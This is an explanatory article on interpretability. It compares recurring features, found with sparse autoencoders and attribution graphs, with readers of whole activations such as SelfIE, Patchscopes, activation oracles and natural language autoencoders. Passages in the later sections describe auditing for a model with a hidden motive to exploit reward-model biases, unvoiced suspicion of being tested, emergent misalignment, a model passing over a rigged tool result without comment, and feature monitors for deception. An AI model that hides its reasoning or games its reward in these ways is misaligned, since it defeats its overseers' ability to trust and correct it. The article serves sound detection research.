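# Features Across Many Inputs or the Whole State for One Input: Two Ways to Group a Neural Network's Activations

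## Background: activations, features and states

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. An activation is the list, or vector, of these numbers at one layer for one input or part of an input. Training adjusts the connections between layers until the outputs are good, but engineers don't decide what the numbers in between should represent. Interpretability researchers try to work that out after training.

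Researchers disagree about which unit to use when describing a network's activations. Much of the best-known work is on features, units inside the model that are active to some degree on many different inputs. Other researchers try to describe the whole activation that a single input produces, called its state, as one unit. Others study regions, the parts of activation space where the states of similar inputs gather. The best unit for describing what a network represents may depend on what one wants to know.

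### A table of inputs and neurons

A layer's activations can be arranged in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues do in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). Each row holds the layer's activations for one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations across all the inputs. For a language model, each row usually corresponds to a token, one of the words or word fragments into which the model splits its text.

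Take an invented layer with two neurons and four pictures as inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 3 | 1 |
| Red circle | 3 | −1 |
| Blue square | −3 | 1 |
| Blue circle | −3 | −1 |

A state is one row. The row for the red square, (3, 1), contains everything the layer computed about that picture, but it doesn't show what the red square has in common with the other pictures. Someone who saw only this row could not tell that the 3 relates to colour and the 1 to shape.

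Comparing rows shows that going from blue to red adds (6, 0), whatever the shape, and going from circle to square adds (0, 2), whatever the colour. Each of these is a direction, meaning a fixed vector in activation space along which activations can lie further or less far. The two directions recover both colour and shape. Anyone who knows the first three rows can also predict the fourth by subtracting (0, 2) from the blue square's activations. In this picture, a feature is a pattern that holds across rows.

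Sorting the rows into groups gives a different result. Clustering methods group rows that lie close together, and a common measure of success is the within-cluster sum of squares, which adds up each row's squared distance from the centre of its group. If the groups are red and blue, the centres are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), every row lies 1 away from its centre, and the sum is 4. If the groups are squares and circles, every row lies 3 away and the sum is 36. A method that has to form two groups will therefore group the rows by colour. These groups don't distinguish shape, even though the layer records it without error. Four groups would distinguish shape, but only by putting each picture in a group of its own.

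The columns are a poor guide too, although they happen to work in this table. If we rotate all four points by 45 degrees, the red square moves to roughly (1.4, 2.8) and the red circle to (2.8, 1.4). The distances between rows stay the same, so the clusters remain, and the two directions do too. But each neuron now responds to a mixture of colour and shape. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called "polysemantic". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it seems rare for a neuron in a large language model to match one clean feature. This is the main reason researchers moved from single neurons to directions.

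### Linear representation and superposition

The claim that networks generally work like the coloured shapes goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, an activation h is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the input at hand. The red square is (3, 0) + (0, 1), and the blue circle is the same sum with both signs reversed. The weak version holds only that some concepts have such directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one, among them features spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

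If the strong version were exactly true and someone had the complete list of directions, the argument over units would matter much less, because the list of strengths would contain everything in the row. The argument matters because nobody has a complete list of directions for a real model.

One obstacle is that a model may use more features than its layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles. Suppose the two-neuron layer also has to record whether a picture is striped, and does so by adding (1, 1). A striped red circle then gives (4, 0). The second number is halfway between square and circle, so it no longer shows the shape. The network can tolerate this interference if stripes are rare. Elhage and colleagues showed this trade-off in a small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features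 were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study how many features a layer can hold in superposition. They distinguish representing features linearly from decoding them linearly, because a layer may store features as a weighted sum even when a simple linear measurement cannot recover each one. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough. With linear decoding, about k² log m neurons suffice, and Garg and colleagues proved that one cannot do much better. In both cases,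 the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, provided that few features are active together. So there is room for superposition, but whether it causes the polysemantic neurons in large language models is less certain, since such neurons can also arise in networks with more neurons than they need.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a labelled property of the input. A probe for shape on the four pictures would learn to use the sign of the second number and would classify all four correctly, whereas clustering missed shape altogether on the same data. The probe can find a small difference because the labels specify which one to find, but it doesn't help with properties that nobody thought to label.

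Steering means changing an activation while the model runs, usually by adding a vector, and observing the output. Adding (6, 0) to the state of the blue square turns it into the state of the red square. If the network then answers "red", its later layers evidently use that direction. A successful probe cannot establish this, because an activation can contain information that has no effect on what the model does. But Barez and colleagues point out that steering a language model towards or away from refusing requests may involve only one of several structures that the model uses to represent refusal.

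### Vehicle and content

Researchers have used the word "feature" both for things inside the model and for things in the input, which has caused a good deal of confusion. A philosopher of mind collected examples in the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In the 2020 paper that launched research on circuits, Olah and colleagues describe features as connected by weights, so features are parts of the network. Elsewhere in the paper, they count the heads of dogs, which are parts of the picture, among "dog related features". Elhage and colleagues mostly mean properties of the input, such as the colour red, but also call curve detectors features.

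Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing inside a system that carries it, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this distinction to interpretability researchers because it separates the question of what a model represents (for instance, whether it keeps track of who its user is) from the question of what in the model does the representing (a neuron, a direction, or something else). Features, states and regions are competing answers to the second question.

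Definitions of "feature" still differ. Elhage and colleagues considered three and tentatively settled on a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text alone, which exists whether or not any model computes it. Barez and colleagues place it in the model, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Even among definitions that place features in the model, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits. The simplest remedy is to call the unit inside the model a "feature" and what it stands for in the input a "property".

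According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions that a pattern in an activation must meet to be a vehicle. It must reliably carry information about a property, and the system must use that information. One example is grammatical number. If a probe can tell from an activation whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the first condition is met. If erasing that information makes the model produce verbs that no longer agree with their subjects, the second is met too. A representation must also be capable of error, and probing and intervening together can provide evidence of an error. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb. That is reason to think the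 model had misrepresented the subject.

These conditions do not require the vehicle to be a direction. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that representation in such models is largely global and does not break down into stable local parts, which would favour larger units. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, expects several kinds of vehicle in the same network, including directions and the distances between activations, which a transformer's attention mechanism can use. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network. They would judge each division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control for a given purpose.

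### What "the full state" can mean

The whole state is obvious in a network with one layer and one row per picture, but not in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. At every token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After any layer, the vector at one position is the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added there. Some components of each layer work on one position at a time, while the attention modules carry information between positions.

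A text of 1,000 tokens in a model with 40 layers therefore produces 40,000 of these vectors. "The full state" can mean any one of them, or all of them together. Attention can fetch information from earlier positions, so what the model computes next depends on more than the vector at the current token. Yet most methods read a single vector, including many verbalisers, which are language models trained to describe an activation in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls the activation the state of the computation at a layer, and notes that each verbaliser of the type it examines covers just one layer. Such a method is "whole-state" in the sense that it reads every number in one vector, but that vector is a small part of what the model computed.

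Several experiments show that a verbaliser's results depend on which tokens and layers it reads. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), verbalisers given the activations of every token in a prompt did better than those given the activations of one well-chosen token on all evaluations except Taboo. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found that reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 raised the benchmark score by 0.025, and that reading five adjacent layers raised it by 0.05. The choice of layer can also affect what a verbaliser reveals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined a model with a hidden motive to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training. A verbaliser reading a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the general idea of such biases,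 while another reading a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

### Why the unit matters to an auditor

People who check a model before release want to know things its answers may not reveal, such as whether it takes its own statement to be false. Williams and colleagues note that lying, as philosophers usually define it, requires beliefs, so a lie detector that uses activations must find something in them that functions as a belief. Early attempts trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that these probes generalised badly, and that information about truth counts as a belief only if it drives the model's behaviour.

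An auditor also wants to know whether the model suspects it is being tested, because a model that does may behave better than it otherwise would. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the direct approach of giving a verbaliser an activation and asking whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead had their verbaliser describe activations of Claude Opus 4.6 without asking it a question. The descriptions showed signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's own output never mentioned it. They consider the figures useful for comparing evaluations, since nobody can observe what the model really believed.

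The choice of unit affects what an auditor could find in a case like this. With a known direction for "this is a test", an auditor can check every token using little compute and compare results across conversations, but can't detect a suspicion for which nobody has yet found a direction. A description of the whole state might include that suspicion without the auditor asking about it, but might also include one that isn't there. Grouping states by similarity could show that a conversation resembles known tests, unless suspicion is present in every state but has too small an effect, compared with the conversation's topic, to determine the groups, as with shape and colour in the four pictures.

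## The case for features that recur across inputs

Two directions describe the four pictures completely, and so does a list of four states, because two properties with two values each can combine in only four ways. With ten independent yes-or-no properties, ten directions are enough, but a list of whole states needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, one for every combination. With thirty properties, the list has more than a billion entries.

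A main reason to look for features, according to Bricken, Templeton and colleagues in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), is that the space of a model's possible internal states grows exponentially with the model's size. They saw no way to search or list such a space without first breaking it into parts that people can understand one at a time.

The argument assumes that the properties are independent and that their effects on the activation add up. If only a dozen of the 1,024 combinations ever occurred, a list of a dozen states would work just as well. Language seems closer to the case that favours features, since almost any mixture of properties, such as being French, angry or about tax, may occur in a text. Most properties are also absent from any particular text, so the list of active features for one token can be short even when the full dictionary is very long.

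Recurring features also help explain what a model does on new inputs. A record of the state produced by one sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge is little help in explaining the next sentence, unless someone adds a rule for which differences between states matter. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that training pushes models towards such shared units. The bridge appears in training data under many descriptions, in many languages and perhaps in pictures, and a model predicts the following text better if all of these lead to one internal representation. If a distinction never improves prediction, the model won't learn it. They also use features to explain regions. Different cats activate "furriness", "pointy-earedness" and many other features, so their states lie close together.

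The third argument is that researchers can change a single direction on any input, as (6, 0) turns blue into red whatever the shape. Swapping one whole state for another changes colour, shape and everything else at once, so they can't tell which change affected the output. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its presence in the activation up to an explanation of what the network computes. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

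### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

All three arguments require a way to find the directions. Individual neurons don't reliably match them, and a probe finds only properties that somebody has labelled. One alternative is to train a model whose neurons each respond to one kind of thing from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, in some cases only one, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

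They explain why using an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on in two situations, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two situations. This persuaded them to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

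Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the encoder first computes a strength for every entry:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activation, wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers for entry i, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The list of strengths is the sparse code, since most of them should be zero. The decoder then adds up the entries' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector c:

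x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, an SAE with more entries than the layer has neurons could copy the activation. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Training uses no labels and no information about what the model later does with the activation.

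The red square, (3, 1), could for example be encoded with a dictionary of four entries: red (1, 0), blue (−1, 0), square (0, 1) and circle (0, −1). Red and blue need separate entries because strengths can't be negative. If the encoder uses the same four directions, every bᵢ is −0.1, c is zero and λ is 0.2, then the encoder computes 2.9 for red, −3.1 for blue, 0.9 for square and −1.1 for circle. ReLU turns these values into the code (2.9, 0, 0.9, 0), and the decoder returns (2.9, 0.9). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76, and the loss is 0.78. With every bᵢ at zero, the reconstruction would be perfect but the loss would rise to 0.80. The penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of the features it finds.

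Two common variants avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on the size of the strengths. With k = 2 and no bias, it would encode the red square as (3, 0, 1, 0) and rebuild it exactly. A JumpReLU SAE gives each entry a threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. With every threshold at 0.5, it would produce the same code.

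Because of the sparsity penalty, an SAE's economy depends partly on the size of its dictionary. Suppose the dictionary contained an entry for the red square as a whole, pointing along (3, 1). At strength 3.16, that entry would rebuild the picture exactly for a penalty of 0.63, which is less than 0.78. If the dictionary has room for four entries, the lowest loss on the four pictures therefore comes from giving each picture its own entry, which makes the dictionary a list of states. With ten properties, one entry per picture would take 1,024 entries, so a smaller dictionary has to use shared directions.

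Something similar happened in a real dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, where over a hundred entries responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. They suggest that such entries may belong to a family that varies by both word and context. If 100 words and 100 contexts combined freely, it would take 200 entries to represent the words and contexts separately and 10,000 to represent every combination.

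The entries in a trained dictionary have no labels, so researchers collect the inputs that activate each entry most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what those inputs have in common. To check a label, researchers can give it to a language model and ask the model to predict how active the entry will be on unseen text. Bricken and colleagues drew examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one reads only their strongest examples.

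### How many features a layer can store

An SAE can find a feature only if the network has stored it in a form that the encoder can read. Garg and colleagues bound the number of neurons this requires, with a figure of k² log m for linear decoding of m features with at most k active together. The k² comes from interference, because a linear reading of one feature picks up a little of every other active feature. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then k active features together disturb the reading by less than ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so keeping the overlaps that small requires d to grow with k²/ε², but only logarithmically with m.

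That result covers every combination of k features, including the least favourable. On a typical input, the overlaps have different signs and mostly cancel. Vompa (2026) proved in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that about k log m neurons are then enough. With a million features, 100 of them active, and a tolerated error of 0.5 on strengths between −1 and 1, the worst-case construction needs roughly two million neurons, more than one per feature. By Vompa's formula, about 15,000 neurons give a 99% chance of reading every feature within that error on a given input, if there is no other noise.

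Vompa's guarantee assumes that feature directions are chosen at random, independently of which features occur together. In trained networks, related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions. This helps when the features appear together, as they usually do, but may cause errors on less familiar combinations, such as Christmas in July.

The bounds also bear on what an SAE might miss. A standard SAE's encoder is a linear reading with a bias and a ReLU added, and Garg and colleagues showed that these additions barely raise the worst-case capacity. Vompa infers that language models, which can in principle decode in several steps, might store features too densely for an SAE to read. Bricken and colleagues had the opposite concern, that more powerful methods might recover features the model itself cannot use. They chose the SAE partly for this reason, since its encoder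 resembles one of the model's own layers. Deciding between these concerns would take evidence about how trained models read their own activations, which neither theorem provides.

The theorems also don't show that real models store features this way. Garg and colleagues assume the weighted sum and ask how many features would fit. Their result covers a single layer, and they note that a next layer with d neurons can take only d linear readings, so it must do more than extract the features one by one. Shi and colleagues add that computing new features can require more width than storing them, at least for certain families of yes-or-no tasks.

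Garg and colleagues also found that the direction along which a network writes a feature may differ from the direction along which a probe reads it. The two can be nearly perpendicular, and decoding still works as long as each reading direction is nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing directions. If all the vectors have a length close to one, the two directions must nearly coincide. An SAE learns the writing direction as its decoder weights and the reading direction as its encoder weights, and steering depends on the writing direction.

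### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues tried the method in 2023 on a small language model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in the part they studied. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and examined one with 4,096 entries in detail.

One entry responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this entry was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron matched it, and the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team set the entry to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, and when they held entries at high values, the model generated text that fitted their labels. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point, and an SAE on that model had an entry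 whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the first entry's. This is some of the best early evidence that a feature can recur across models as well as inputs, though the team had picked examples that were easy to test.

To check whether typical entries were as clear, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he had no idea what it represented, and the median feature scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. In an automated test, a language model used the labels to guess which words a feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its entries responded to single words, and the team could make little sense of the others,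 so the clear features did not come from the text alone.

The dictionary's features were clear, but they did not capture everything in the layer's activations. When the team replaced those activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a commercial model by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left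 about 12 million in use.

The best-known entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones included other landmarks. It was active on descriptions in several languages and on photographs, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. The view predicts this kind of generalisation to new inputs. More abstract entries behaved similarly. One was active on mistakes in code in several programming languages, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose.

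The team then steered the model to test whether it used these directions. With the bridge entry held at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the code-error entry on correct code made the model predict an error message, and pushing the entry far below zero on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug. The team had labelled the entries using inputs where they were active and then changed them on inputs where they weren't, so the results support the claim that a direction has the same role in different contexts. However, the steering strengths were far outside the normal range, and such tests show what a direction can do more clearly than what it ordinarily does.

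The 34-million-entry dictionary still had large gaps. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the team found entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own entry depended heavily on how often it appeared in the training data. The team estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active entries. Information can still be present without its own entry, because a few general entries together can pick out something specific. "Large non-capital city" and "in New York state", for example, would identify New York City. Combining entries this way is economical, as the argument for recurring features intends, but a search of the dictionary for one label can then fail even when the activation contains the relevant information.

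### How frontier laboratories use features

By 2025, laboratories were using SAEs to investigate unwanted behaviour in their own models. One example was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. OpenAI used an SAE to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o.

The researchers had compared a model before and after they trained it on bad advice, using one dictionary of 2 million entries from GPT-4o's base model. Several of the entries that rose the most were related to misaligned personas and had a causal effect on the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several of the entries that fell the most were related to helpful assistants and had a causal effect on good behaviour. A shared dictionary makes such a comparison simple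 because researchers can measure the same entry in both models. Later, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the features that contributed to particular misaligned outputs.

Anthropic used features while it was training Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of notes on that model's system card, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b* of the same notes describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from training and monitored features for deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated. Running a dictionary of features over many transcripts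 takes less work than having people study each one, and the results can be compared across transcripts because the dictionary's entries stay the same.

These uses require only that some of the dictionary's entries are reliable. The dictionary doesn't have to be complete or match the model's own units, which SAEs have sometimes failed to recover in cases where researchers knew what those units were. The labels still need care, because a model can represent lying when it is reading about a lie, which Templeton and colleagues warned is different from being able to lie or actually lying. An active "deception" feature is a reason to read the transcript, but doesn't by itself show that the model is deceiving anyone.

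### Explaining a single prompt with shared features

Recurring features can describe what many inputs have in common, and they can also help explain how a model arrives at its output on one prompt. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, use them this way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder uses a few active features to predict the output of one of the model's processing steps from that step's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

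The transcoder can replace the parts of the model that it imitates. In a small 18-layer model, the resulting "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. To study one prompt, the researchers add error terms to correct the remaining differences, and they fix the attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

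With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the strength of the first multiplied by a weight. A feature at strength 2 with a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the second feature's input. The graph has a node for every active feature, input token, error term and possible output, and the connections into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning step removes those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%.

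Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised a link between the two cities or might first identify the state, and the graph contained both a direct route and a route through features for Texas. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment combines the arguments about generalisation and intervention, because features identified on one input had the predicted effect on another.

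In a second case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet. Features for possible final words, including "rabbit", were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing those features at the line break changed the second line's final word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Only part of the explanation of a single prompt is made of shared units. The error terms and attention patterns are specific to that prompt, and nobody can interpret the error terms. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later extended the method to explain attention patterns through features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for openly released models, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers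 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which a researcher must group and label by hand. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced the company's verbaliser, said that SAEs and attribution graphs had taught the company a great deal but still produced complex outputs that researchers have to interpret.

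## The case for reading the whole state of one input

People who audit a model often start from a single transcript in which it did something odd. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an example from the pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The auditors wanted to know what the model was representing on that transcript, such as whether it had worked out the answer in advance and whether it registered the mismatch.

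An auditor can treat the activation at one token as the unit of analysis and describe its contents in ordinary language, instead of interpreting the many nodes of an attribution graph.

The simplest argument for reading the whole state of one input is that a dictionary of features covers only what it has entries for. Even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked entries for many London boroughs that the model could name. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) extends this point to every method with a fixed inventory. Probes are limited to their labelled classes, and the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of a model into a ranking of possible next tokens, is limited to the model's vocabulary. English also has a fixed vocabulary, but its words can combine to describe things that nobody listed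 in advance.

A sentence can also express which properties belong together. The list "red, blue, square, circle" fits both a picture of a red square and a blue circle and a picture of a red circle and a blue square. Similarly, the features "Russian", "English" and "user" could all be active whether a Russian speaker is writing in English or an English speaker is asking about Russian.

The sentence is an improvement only if the state distinguishes the two cases. If the two-neuron layer just added the vectors for the two shapes, both pictures would give (0, 0) and be impossible to tell apart. If a network's task depends on the distinction, the network has to store it somewhere, perhaps along extra directions for each pairing. A dictionary could include those directions, but it would need an entry for every pairing, whereas English needs only the separate words and a rule for combining them.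 Similarly, Steinhardt argues in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) that an efficient explanation has to be compositional because much of what happens in a network is compositional, and proposes training AI assistants to produce such explanations.

A verbaliser may be able to read information that SAEs and linear probes could miss because the model doesn't store it along directions. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser powerful enough to do this could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

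### Letting a model read its own activations

Language models can repeat or summarise a passage in their prompt without special training. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) applies this ability to an activation instead of a passage. The method runs the model on the prompt under study and saves the activation at one layer and token. It then runs the same model on a second prompt, which consists of a placeholder and a request to summarise the message. At an early layer, it replaces the placeholder's vector with the saved activation, and the model summarises the activation as if it were the message.

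Language models tend to keep writing, so part of the summary may be unrelated to the activation. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation might contain information about the whole statement or only about the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word by how much the activation raises its probability, given the words before it. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.60 with the activation and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.59. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.80 either way, its score is 0, and the model probably added it from general knowledge.

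In tests on text-based games, the method had to identify from an activation which of two conditions an object was in. It recovered 60–80% of this information, about as much as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the same operation. A researcher chooses the activation, the second prompt, and the position and layer at which to insert the activation, and can also insert it into a different model. What the researcher learns depends on the second prompt. "The capital of X is", with the activation in place of X, tests whether a country's capital can be decoded, while "Tell me facts about X" is more open-ended. When the paper applied the method to the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive early layers, the outputs first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression and finally Alexander. The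 logit lens mostly fails in these layers.

When an activation is moved to a new prompt, it is the output's only source of information from the original text. But the layers after the insertion can add information of their own. An activation that represents only France could lead to the output "Paris" because the later layers can retrieve the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the later layers can decode the information from the activation, which is weaker than saying that the activation already contained it.

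### Training a reader on known answers

These untrained methods are also brittle. A model's early layers normally receive word encodings, which look quite different from activations in its middle layers. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, attribute the brittleness to this mismatch. Their solution, first released in 2024, was to train a copy of the model to read activations. They call the task of answering open-ended questions about an activation LatentQA.

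Training requires activations paired with questions whose answers are already known. Pan and colleagues obtained them by putting an instruction before an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" The model answers like a pirate, and another language model writes questions and answers about its behaviour, such as how the assistant will speak. The reader model learns to answer each question from the activations. The full dataset contains 16,732 items about goals, personas and information in the prompt.

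A reader could succeed on this task by recognising the word "pirate" in the activations of the instruction. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues sometimes gave it only the activations from the question about the sky. The model's attention has already carried information about the pirate forward to those tokens, so the reader can still find the answer, but only in the activations of tokens unrelated to pirates.

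In one test, the model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a particular scientist. The trained reader received only the activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the whole conversation. The reader identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 and 77.3 points more often than SelfIE. The text could be ambiguous. For example, when the model played Claude Shannon and hinted at work on codebreaking, its words fitted Alan Turing just as well. An auditor might want to read the state because it can hold such a distinction before the text shows it.

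*Activation Oracles*, from December 2025, describes readers with broader training. An activation oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation and a question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the reader's second layer, the researchers change the vector h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the activation to insert. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, they shrink v to length 10 before adding it. This lets one oracle accept activations from several layers, and even differences between two activations. It also removes the activation's length, so an oracle can't distinguish (3, 1) from (6, 2). Strictly speaking, it reads the direction of the whole state.

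The oracles learn from three tasks. The first is the LatentQA set of questions about instructions. The second turns seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data. The three tasks together had about a million examples. Oracles trained on all three did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. They were trained only on activations from the original models, but could sometimes interpret activations from fine-tuned copies, including copies trained to hide a secret word that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

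### Natural language autoencoders

All of these training methods except predicting nearby text require researchers to know something about what an activation contains. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which need no known answer because they test whether a description is good enough to rebuild the activation. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, an English description takes the place of an SAE's code.

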